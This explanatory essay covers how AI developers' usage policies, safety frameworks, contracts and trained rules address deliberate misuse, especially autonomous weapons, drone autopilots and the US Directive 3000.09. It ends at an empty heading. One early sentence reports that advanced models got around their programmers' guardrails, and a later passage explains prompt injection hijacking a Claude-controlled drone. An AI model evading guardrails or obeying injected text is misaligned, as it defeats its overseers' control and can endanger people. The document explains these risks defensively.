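# How AI developers' safety policies address deliberate misuse, including autonomous weapons

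## Basic terms and the documents that set developers' rules

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish rules on what people may do with those models. Many of the rules cover ordinary product matters, but others are meant to stop people from deliberately causing harm, such as by writing malicious software, making a biological weapon, defrauding pensioners or surveilling a population. The companies spread these rules over several documents, some more binding than others, and take much of the vocabulary from older fields, especially arms control and military policy.

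### Deliberate misuse and dual use

*Deliberate misuse* occurs when an AI system does what its user asked, and either the user intends harm or the developer forbids the use as harmful. In an accident, nobody wants the result, as when a model gives a nurse the wrong dose or a drone mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. A third problem arises when a model pursues aims of its own that depart from what its user and developer want. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the arms control writer Michael Klare (2026) says the Trump administration became warier of AI partly because of evidence of such behaviour, in which advanced models got around programmers' guardrails.

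Better engineering and training do little to prevent misuse, because the system is working as designed and a more capable model is also more useful for harmful purposes. Engineering helps more with accidents, and training may help more with models that misbehave on their own. To prevent misuse, the developer needs to know who is asking and why, which is rarely clear from a typed request.

What a rule can achieve depends on who is misusing the model. A lone individual usually lacks skill or materials, so the worry is *uplift*, meaning how much the model adds to what that person could do with other available tools. A criminal group already has some skill and gains mostly from scale, for example by sending more fraudulent messages in more languages for less money. A state has laboratories, intelligence services and often its own AI models, so closing its accounts may only make it switch to another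 model. Klare recounts that when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in computer code, experts soon concluded that other companies, including some Chinese ones, had similar abilities or soon would.

States also make the law, so a use that a developer forbids as harmful may be lawful, and the government may regard it as legitimate defence. In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the US Defense Department not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. The Pentagon had already adopted a policy in January that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.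 Such a use counts as misuse only because the developer has forbidden it, so calling it misuse does not imply that the developer is right or that the government is wrong.

Even when everyone agrees on which purposes are bad, the same knowledge, tools and capabilities often serve both good and bad ones. These are called *dual-use*. The software that steers a small drone is an example. To deliver medicine to a village clinic, it plans a route, holds its course when the satellite signal drops out, and uses a camera to recognise the landing spot. A drone that attacks a lorry needs the same functions, but uses the camera to recognise the lorry. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the quadcopters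 could correct their flight paths after losing the radio link and could identify and prioritise targets by onboard vision. A developer cannot tell from navigation code where a drone will be sent, and forbidding such software altogether would also prevent the clinic's deliveries.

### Autonomous weapons and degrees of human control

The American debate takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the Trump administration) first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by a human operator. To select is to identify an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack, and "engage" is the military word for attack.

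The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, a drone built to find and destroy radar transmitters, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s, as Just Security points out.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. "Fire and forget" homing missiles count as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that make the chosen target the only one the missile's seeker is likely to find.

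Much therefore depends on what counts as a specific group. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive's definition does not settle whether a person has still selected the targets if the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, yet the weapon's classification depends on the answer.

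The two definitions also use different criteria, capability and intent, so a single machine may seem to satisfy both. An autonomous weapon *can* act without an operator, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has picked. The defence company Anduril makes Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, and has marketed them as having a supervising operator. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person must make the final decision to attack or abort. On that account, a software setting and a standing procedure keep a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous, and an army could change both without building anything new.

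Public argument mostly uses another vocabulary, that of the "loop" of decisions leading to an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for members of Congress, matches it to the directive's categories:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. This is the semi-autonomous weapon.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can halt it. The directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and counts it as a type of autonomous weapon.
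- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks with no further human action. This is what people usually mean by "fully autonomous".

How well an operator can supervise a weapon depends on how much time and information they have. Under the directive, the operator should be able to stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is hard when the weapon is intercepting missiles that arrive within seconds of each other.

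It is uncertain whether any army has fielded a modern weapon of the last type. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy on board and that Russia is the closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

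Large AI models are relevant here mostly as part of software that recommends targets. Such a program might combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages, then give an officer a ranked list of things to strike. If the officer decides what to strike, the program has not selected a target as the directive uses the term, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model (one of the most capable models) within an autonomous weapon.

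CSIS objects that focusing on the drone or missile overlooks the software that makes the decision. It argues that software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones and determines when they strike is selecting and engaging targets, even though the drones carry the explosives, and it wants the definition to name such software explicitly. The argument is strong when the software sends its choices straight to the weapons. It doesn't apply when an officer must approve the list of targets, although an officer with only a few seconds for each one may approve it without any real review. Whether software recommends targets or selects them therefore depends on how people use it, which its developer may not be able to see.

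### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Congressional Research Service (2026) note on the policy, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that it does. Michael Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no requirement to keep a human in the loop, although many officials and commentators have read the directive as imposing one.

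The directive subjects autonomous weapons to review rather than banning them. Senior officials must approve a weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. The panel at each stage consists of the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third official, who is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot. They also check a legal review at both stages, along with the testing plans at the first and the test results at the second.

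Several types of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones, as long as they select only equipment as targets and never people;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets out a process for approving fully autonomous offensive weapons and does not prohibit them, though Just Security interprets it to mean that the US military does not currently authorise them. The Pentagon has not said publicly that it has never used the approval process for such weapons.

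The directive is of limited use to an AI developer for three reasons. It binds only the Defense Department, not other agencies such as the CIA. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it covers the navigation software in the earlier example only once someone arms the drone. And its stated aim is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. It adds little on deliberate unlawful strikes beyond referring to the law of war and the rules of engagement.

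The word "appropriate" has drawn the most criticism. It has no agreed definition, and the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon's surroundings. A missile defence battery at sea, for example, calls for different rules than a drone over a town. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity from the 2012 version. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, stressed in an annotated copy for the think tank CNAS (2023) that the sentence had not changed. He added that a change would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around the sentence.

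Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The directive itself evidently survived, because on 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the definitions given here are those of January 2023.

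### The four instruments

An AI developer cannot issue directives to an army, or to anyone else outside the company. It has four instruments of its own.

A developer's *usage policy* is the published list of what customers and users may and may not do with its products. It binds everyone who accepts the terms of service, and the developer enforces it by blocking requests and closing accounts.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published plan that sets out which safeguards the company must have in place if its strongest models have certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework binds the developer but not its customers. The company's own executives and board are mainly responsible for enforcing it, and they can also rewrite it.

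The *customer contract* binds the developer and the customer that signs it, and it can loosen or tighten the general policy for that customer. Either side can go to court over a breach, but stopping the service is quicker. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one such contract, which cites Directive 3000.09. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, and that it would supply its models only through the cloud and run the safety controls itself so that it could check compliance independently. By contrast, it said, other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI was defending a disputed deal against a rival's objections, but a developer that cannot observe a classified system does have little means of enforcing a policy there. The power to cut off service to military customers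 is now in doubt, because the White House has told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

The last category is *rules trained into the model*. Developers write down how a model should behave, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the model to follow them, so that it refuses certain requests whoever makes them. These rules shape the model's behaviour directly, so no one has to read a log or close an account. But users can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal, and the developer can train a different version for a favoured customer. OpenAI stated that it was not providing the Pentagon with models that lacked safety training.

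## What usage policies forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their usage policies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), posted on 8 October, summarised the new rules for its Claude models, which would take effect on 12 November. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November.

Anthropic's usage policy is much longer than OpenAI's. OpenAI states most of its prohibitions in phrases of a few words and leaves readers to work out what they cover, while Anthropic gives examples. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts 17 pages in the PDF of Anthropic's policy and 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to every user, one more than in the previous version.

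AI developers' usage policies forbid much of the same conduct, including malicious hacking, fraud, terrorism, election interference, child sexual abuse material and weapons. Several of these fields have both harmful and harmless uses, so a policy needs some test to tell them apart. In computer security, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows a tester to search a system for flaws if its owner has agreed. For surveillance, the test is whether the person being tracked has consented, whether the software uses old records or tracks them live. Neither test is much use for weapons, because their targets never consent.

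Anthropic's rules apply to its direct customers and to people who use Claude through a cloud company or another firm's product. They also make users responsible for their agents, programs in which the model takes a series of steps by itself, such as browsing the web or running code. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German software teams, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that a customer cannot excuse a breach by saying that the agent acted on its own.

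Rijo points out that Anthropic also now reserves the right to suspend an account if it suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one, though it has added a warning as a milder response. Anthropic says that a user whose request is automatically blocked has not necessarily broken the policy. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced a rule wrongly.

### The weapons clauses

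On weapons, the two policies compare as follows.

| | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons | Bans their "development, procurement, or use" | Bans developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing them |
| Software and parts | No separate rule | Bans software and components for testing or operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement" |
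| Drones and vehicles | No separate rule | Bans putting weapons on drones, vehicles and other unmanned or autonomous platforms, and developing delivery systems |
| Buying and selling | Bans procurement, whether legal or not | Bans illegal purchases, sales and transfers, and getting round licensing or export controls |
| CBRN weapons and explosives | Same phrase as for conventional weapons | Separate, longer list, running from design and uranium enrichment to planning a weapon's deployment |
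| Damage to other people's systems | Bans destroying, compromising or breaching another's system or property | Bans disrupting critical infrastructure, interfering with military bases and breaking into computers or devices |
| National security work | Requires OpenAI's review and approval | No general approval rule, but Anthropic may agree different terms with some government customers |

OpenAI's one-line rule is broader than Anthropic's in two respects. It covers procurement without distinguishing legal from illegal purchases, so, read literally, it forbids a sport shooter from asking ChatGPT to compare target rifles before visiting a licensed dealer. It also covers use, which would include advice on adjusting the sights. OpenAI probably does not mean to forbid either request, but the wording does not exempt them. Anthropic forbids only illegal purchases of conventional weapons. It has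 no general ban on helping someone use such weapons, although its separate rule against facilitating violence would apply if the shooter planned to attack somebody.

Anthropic's rule is more explicit about the work that AI models are good at. For example, it mentions "fire control", which covers a program that calculates when a gun should fire. Under OpenAI's policy, an engineer has to decide whether writing that program counts as weapons development, which it most likely does.

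Neither company defines a weapon, and neither makes its ban for ordinary customers depend on how much control a person keeps over the attack. The distinctions in Directive 3000.09 between weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop therefore do not affect these bans. An ordinary customer may not use Claude or ChatGPT to develop a rifle that a soldier aims by hand or a drone that picks its own targets. Human control matters only when a company makes an exception, as OpenAI does for approved national security customers, who must preserve human judgment over the use of force.

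### What Anthropic added in 2026

The earlier text was much shorter. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, preserves the clause that applied from September 2025. It forbade users to make, alter, design or illegally obtain weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or any other system meant to injure or kill people. It also forbade them to get round regulatory controls on weapons, or to develop weaponisation and delivery methods, high-yield explosives or CBRN weapons.

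The November 2026 version adds the rule on software and components, and now mentions drones specifically. It extends the first prohibition to testing and to "retrofitted hardware", such as a commercial quadcopter fitted with a bomb release. On nuclear weapons, it now names enrichment and the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. On biological and chemical agents, the old text mentioned changes that help them evade detection or medical treatment, and the new one adds changes to how deadly they are, how easily they spread and how long they survive in the environment.

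Anthropic describes most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules. That is fair for the rule on fire-control software, since writing such software was arguably already part of designing a weapon. Another change broadens the policy: the 2025 clause referred to systems designed to harm human life, whereas the new one refers to systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". Under the old wording, a company building a small drone that rams other unmanned drones could have argued that its product threatened nobody's life. That argument no longer works, because the product is designed to destroy other drones.

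The additions match the misuse that Anthropic had been finding. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and conventional weapons development is one of its seven categories. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the report details three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The people involved wanted software to design and develop weapons, including firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs. If a rule mentioned only the weapon itself, they could argue that they were just writing code.

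Such requests are hard to set apart because they draw on general skills, according to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how the company's models could be misused. Military planners describe an attack as a "kill chain" of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Each step has traditionally needed trained analysts or engineers, and the team concluded from the misuse cases that general skill in coding and data analysis carries over to this work. Anthropic cannot remove the military ability and keep the general one, so the policy has to forbid particular uses of skills that the company sells to everybody.

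In November 2026, OpenAI revised the text around its weapons wording, adding its existing principles for national security work and setting out when such work needs approval. The weapons wording itself is the same as in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect in October 2025.

### Rules for models that control hardware

Anthropic's policy also has rules for machines that are not weapons but could still hurt someone. Cornelißen lists them among the new parts of the 2026 text. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without a person approving each action, and when the equipment can do at least one of six things:

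- move through a space where people may be present, or on roads, waterways or in airspace;
- apply enough force to injure someone, as a robot arm or a press can;
- control hazardous energy or materials;
- act on the human body, for example by adjusting the dose of a drug;
- control safety systems such as alarms and emergency shutoffs;
- run an industrial process in which a fault could injure workers or the public.

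Anyone who connects Claude to such equipment must meet three conditions under Anthropic's rules. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person steps in or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's servers. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce any safety limits, such as limits on speed, force, temperature, dose or operating area.

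If a farm uses Claude to fly a crop-inspection drone and lets the model choose where it goes next, a trained worker must be able to see the drone and halt it. If the internet connection drops, the drone must hover or land. The flight controller, a separate piece of electronics on board, must block any command that would take the drone over a neighbouring road, even one from Claude. None of these conditions would apply if Claude only drew up the route and the worker checked it before take-off, because the policy exempts plans, code and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out. It also exempts household devices whose worst failure is discomfort or inconvenience, systems that only monitor equipment, and laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments.

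These rules mainly address accidents, but the independent limits also help against deliberate misuse by outsiders. Anthropic tells users to consider prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker who hijacked the farm drone this way still could not send it over the road, because the flight controller blocks that command regardless of why the model gave it.

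Anthropic's policy forbids weapons even if they have a stop button, and it repeats the ban next to its rules on physical actions. Those rules would suit many weapons badly anyway. They require equipment under Claude's control to stop or make itself safe when the connection fails, whereas armies want drones that keep operating when jamming cuts the radio link, like the Ukrainian quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb.

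### Purpose, product and customer

A rule against misuse can depend on what the user wants to achieve, what the user is making, or who the user is. Anthropic's weapons clause depends mostly on what the user is making. An engineer who designs a missile to defend a democracy from invasion breaks it, as an arms smuggler designing one would, though a user with a government contract may be exempt.

A customer's industry makes little difference to what Anthropic's usage policy forbids. Anthropic added a paragraph in 2026 explaining that the policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". A missile manufacturer may therefore use Claude for its payroll. If Claude only applies a fixed formula to the hours worked, no special rule applies. If Claude recommends what each employee should earn, the manufacturer must, like other employers, tell the employee that AI was involved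 and have a qualified person review the recommendation.

In some exceptions, the customer's identity does matter. Anthropic forbids material support for violent extremist organisations, which would presumably include running payroll for a terrorist group. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic also bars some companies because of where they are based or who owns them, regardless of how they plan to use the model.

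OpenAI's weapons rule, like Anthropic's, is based on the product or activity. OpenAI also restricts use by purpose, requiring customers to get approval before using its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. It considers the customer, the proposed use, the safeguards and the customer's commitments to comply, and an exception covers only the customer and use it has approved.

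### Five cases

Suppose a student wants an essay on how armies used land mines in the twentieth century. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's weapons rule applies, since describing past wars is not developing, buying or using a weapon. The student is more likely to break the rules on cheating. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, and Anthropic forbids handing in AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. The weapons rules might apply if the essay covers engineering, such as how a wartime fuse worked and why clearance teams struggled to disarm it. A sufficiently complete account of an old mine is also a design for a new one, and Anthropic forbids designing explosive devices. Anthropic's computer security rules explicitly exempt authorised research, but neither company's weapons rule exempts history or teaching, and neither company specifies where description becomes design.

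Rules on weapons don't apply to an autopilot that keeps a drone carrying medicine on course. Anthropic's rules on physical actions don't apply either if engineers ask Claude for the code and check it before installing it. OpenAI requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions that materially affect people's safety, but it is unclear whether a small course correction in flight would count.

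An autopilot for an army's attack drones is a harder case. Anthropic's clause covers the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", which seems to separate the parts of an armed machine used to attack from other parts, such as a tank's heater. If a drone attacks by crashing into its target, steering is part of the attack, so the clause covers the autopilot. If a drone drops a bomb and flies home, it is unclear from the text whether the autopilot is ordinary navigation or part of a "weapons delivery system", which Anthropic also forbids. OpenAI's ban on weapons development probably covers an autopilot written for either drone, but it is much less clear that it covers a general-purpose autopilot whose buyer later arms the aircraft without telling the programmer.

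The two policies may well differ on systems that jam hostile drones. A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its pilot. It is not obviously "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", although the drone may crash as a result. Directive 3000.09 counts jammers as weapons. Anthropic's ban applies if the company uses the word the same way, but its policy does not make clear whether it does. A system that takes over the drone's controls instead conflicts with another of Anthropic's rules, against gaining unauthorised access to devices, because the hostile pilot has not authorised it. OpenAI's rule against compromising another's system or property covers both methods fairly plainly and makes no exception for self-defence. An army or police force would need OpenAI's approval anyway.

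Code that recognises targets is the clearest of the five under Anthropic's policy, which names targeting. Software that finds tanks in drone video and passes their positions to a missile breaks the rule. OpenAI's shorter wording also forbids it, because the software is part of a weapon. Both conclusions depend on the company knowing what the code is for. The same code for picking out lorries in aerial images might be used to count traffic or to guide an attack.

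It is also unclear whether Anthropic's weapons clause covers software that only recommends targets to an officer. The clause bans software for the "operation of weapons", including targeting. Showing an officer a ranked list of targets does not operate a weapon, but people in the armed forces would certainly call it targeting. Another section of the policy probably covers such software, since it forbids tracking people or their property without consent and gives "battlefield management" as an example.

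That phrase causes problems in the last case, logistics for an army. Planning deliveries of food and boots doesn't break any weapons rule, and Anthropic doesn't exclude any industry, so an army could use Claude for this on ordinary terms. Ammunition is harder to judge because Anthropic forbids planning the deployment of "explosive or improvised explosive devices", wording that seems aimed at people who plant bombs but literally describes artillery shells. A system that shows commanders where their supply convoys and units are during a battle might also count as battlefield management, which Anthropic doesn't define. The term appears in a sentence about tracking people without their consent, so it may not cover an army that tracks its own lorries.

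OpenAI's weapons rule would not affect supplying food and boots, but the customer needs approval if the purpose is national security. Feeding soldiers in the field presumably counts as national security, but it is unclear whether a ministry's order for office furniture does.

### Vague rules and rules with holes

A short, general rule leaves customers unsure of what they may do. Nobody can tell from OpenAI's three nouns whether a jammer is a weapon or whether an autopilot counts as weapons development. A cautious company may give up a harmless project while a bolder competitor goes ahead. OpenAI also decides what its own words mean, usually after the customer has done the work. The advantage of a general rule is that it covers kinds of weapon that nobody had thought of when OpenAI wrote it, and a customer cannot escape it by pointing out that a component is missing from a list.

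OpenAI says that it wants to maximise users' control over its tools while keeping them safe, and that it updates its rules partly so that they are not "overly restrictive". Its wording has also become more general for practical reasons. In January 2024 OpenAI was adding guidance for specific services, but in October 2025 it adopted one set of policies for all its products. Rules that cover both a consumer chatbot and a company's software can't go into much detail about either.

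Detailed rules encourage people to look for whatever the drafter left out. Anthropic's list is several times longer than OpenAI's but still has gaps, as the cases of the jammer and the bomb-dropping drone show. A list also shows dishonest users which words to avoid. Someone who reads that targeting is forbidden can ask for help with "vehicle detection" instead. Anthropic limits the problem by presenting the items in each section as examples, so that an omission does not amount to permission, and by starting the weapons section with a general ban.

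Anthropic's reasons for preferring detail come mostly from other parts of its policy. The company explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that users had found its blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing, and that it would now forbid deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting. Rijo reports that Anthropic narrowed the rule again in 2026, dropping the ban on personalised voter targeting. OpenAI still forbids political campaigning and lobbying outright. The exceptions in Anthropic's old rules on law enforcement also made it hard to understand which uses it permitted, so it rewrote those rules in plainer terms and said that this didn't change what they allowed.

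Anthropic has kept its general ban on weapons and added detail, so its 2026 text both explains and forbids more than the old one. Few ordinary customers need help with fire control, so the stricter terms lose Anthropic little business outside the armed forces. Both companies want to work with governments, and if they publish a broad ban, they have to agree different terms in private. A stricter published clause is therefore a poorer guide to what a military customer may do.

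## How developers narrowed their bans on military work

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all allowed military or intelligence work that their published rules had excluded or seemed to exclude. Each could do so without anyone else's consent. OpenAI and Google deleted wording from their rules, while Anthropic kept its wording but agreed exceptions with chosen agencies. Meta invited American defence users while its published terms still barred military use.

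### How a developer amends its rules

A developer can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes. Customers who dislike the new terms can leave, but they have no vote on them. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and says it works with policymakers, specialists and civil society groups to evaluate it, but the company decides what to change.

Developers now usually warn customers before changing their policies. Anthropic gave a month's notice in 2025 and five weeks' in 2026, and it offers to email customers when the policy changes. OpenAI published its latest revision 30 days before it took effect, but people who want updates have to fill in a form. Notice gives customers time to change a product or find another supplier. It helps much less for non-customers who relied on the rule, such as an engineer who joined the company because of it.

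Anthropic keeps its old policies on its website, each with a link to the one before, so anyone can compare the June 2024 rules with today's. Its announcements are less complete. The one from 2025 covered only "some of the changes". OpenAI links to its previous version and keeps a public changelog going back to February 2021, but the entries are short and can leave out the most important change. When OpenAI removed its ban on military use on 10 January 2024, it recorded only that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

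### Google's pledge of 2018

Google's pledge described what the company itself would build and did not set rules for customers. It followed a dispute over Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google said it would not renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, it published seven principles for its work on AI.

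Alongside the principles, Google listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to a person;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

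The pledge allowed some military work. Google said in the same post that it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The weapons clause might not have ruled out Maven either, because software that sorts video is not a weapon, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how people use the results.

Google described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions, but it also said it was willing to adapt its approach over time. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

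### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, listing "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The revised policies prohibited users from harming themselves or others and listed "develop or use weapons" as an example, but omitted "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which went mostly unnoticed until the investigative news site The Intercept published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) two days later.

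OpenAI gave two explanations. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told the site that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The tools were meant to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed them.

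The second explanation is more informative, because a rewrite that only improved readability would not have allowed new kinds of work. It also describes a real fault in the old rule, which could have stopped OpenAI from helping to protect civilian software just because a military agency was involved. OpenAI could have fixed that with an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but it removed the whole military category instead. Felix declined to say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use.

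Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had warned of the risks of military use in a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the old policy had plainly forbidden military work, while the new one emphasised flexibility and legal compliance. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in a narrow sense. She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

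OpenAI's later policy supports Suchman's reading of the text. The principles for national security partnerships that OpenAI adopted in 2026 do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or targeting, though they promise closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting. The company acknowledges "an evolution in our approach" and attributes it to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats.

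But the old ban may have restricted military use less than its wording suggested. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and the site found custom versions of ChatGPT which suggested that American military personnel were already using it for paperwork.

### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

In *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024), Anthropic instead announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or warn of possible military action early enough for diplomats to try to prevent it. Anthropic said its other restrictions would still apply to these agencies, including those on censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or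 using weapons.

Anthropic decides who qualifies. In *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, it lists what it considers:

- whether its models suit the proposed use;
- the agency's legal powers;
- the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic;
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes;
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under.

This is more selective than deleting a ban, since a police state's intelligence service would presumably fail the last test. It is also harder for outsiders to follow, because the archive of old usage policies shows how the general rules have changed but not what any one agency may do.

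The permitted work soon grew beyond the 2024 examples. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American agencies that handle classified information. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company expected agencies to use them for operational support and strategic planning as well as intelligence analysis. These uses are very different from tracing human traffickers, but they don't show that Anthropic broke its word, because planning and supporting operations need not involve designing a weapon.

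In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, a contractor in which Meta had invested, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

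Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, as Mobile World Live noted in its report on the decision. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not mention these prohibitions. Meta therefore told one group of users that a rule did not apply to them without explaining how this fitted with its terms. Fortune (2024) saw a commercial motive as well as a patriotic one, and interpreted the post as trying to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one.

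### Google withdraws its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google removed its list of technologies that it would not pursue. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), it instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with user goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights.

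Two of the four items on the old list survived in weaker form. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that the company would stay consistent with international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. Google dropped the commitments on weapons and surveillance. It can now approve a weapons project if it judges the benefits large enough, whereas the 2018 text ruled out such projects whatever their benefits.

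Manyika and Hassabis explained that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should be in front. They did not mention that they were withdrawing a promise. When the news agency AFP asked about the deletion, a spokesperson pointed it to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). A year later, Google (2026) wrote that the revised principles still guided its work.

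### Rules that became stricter

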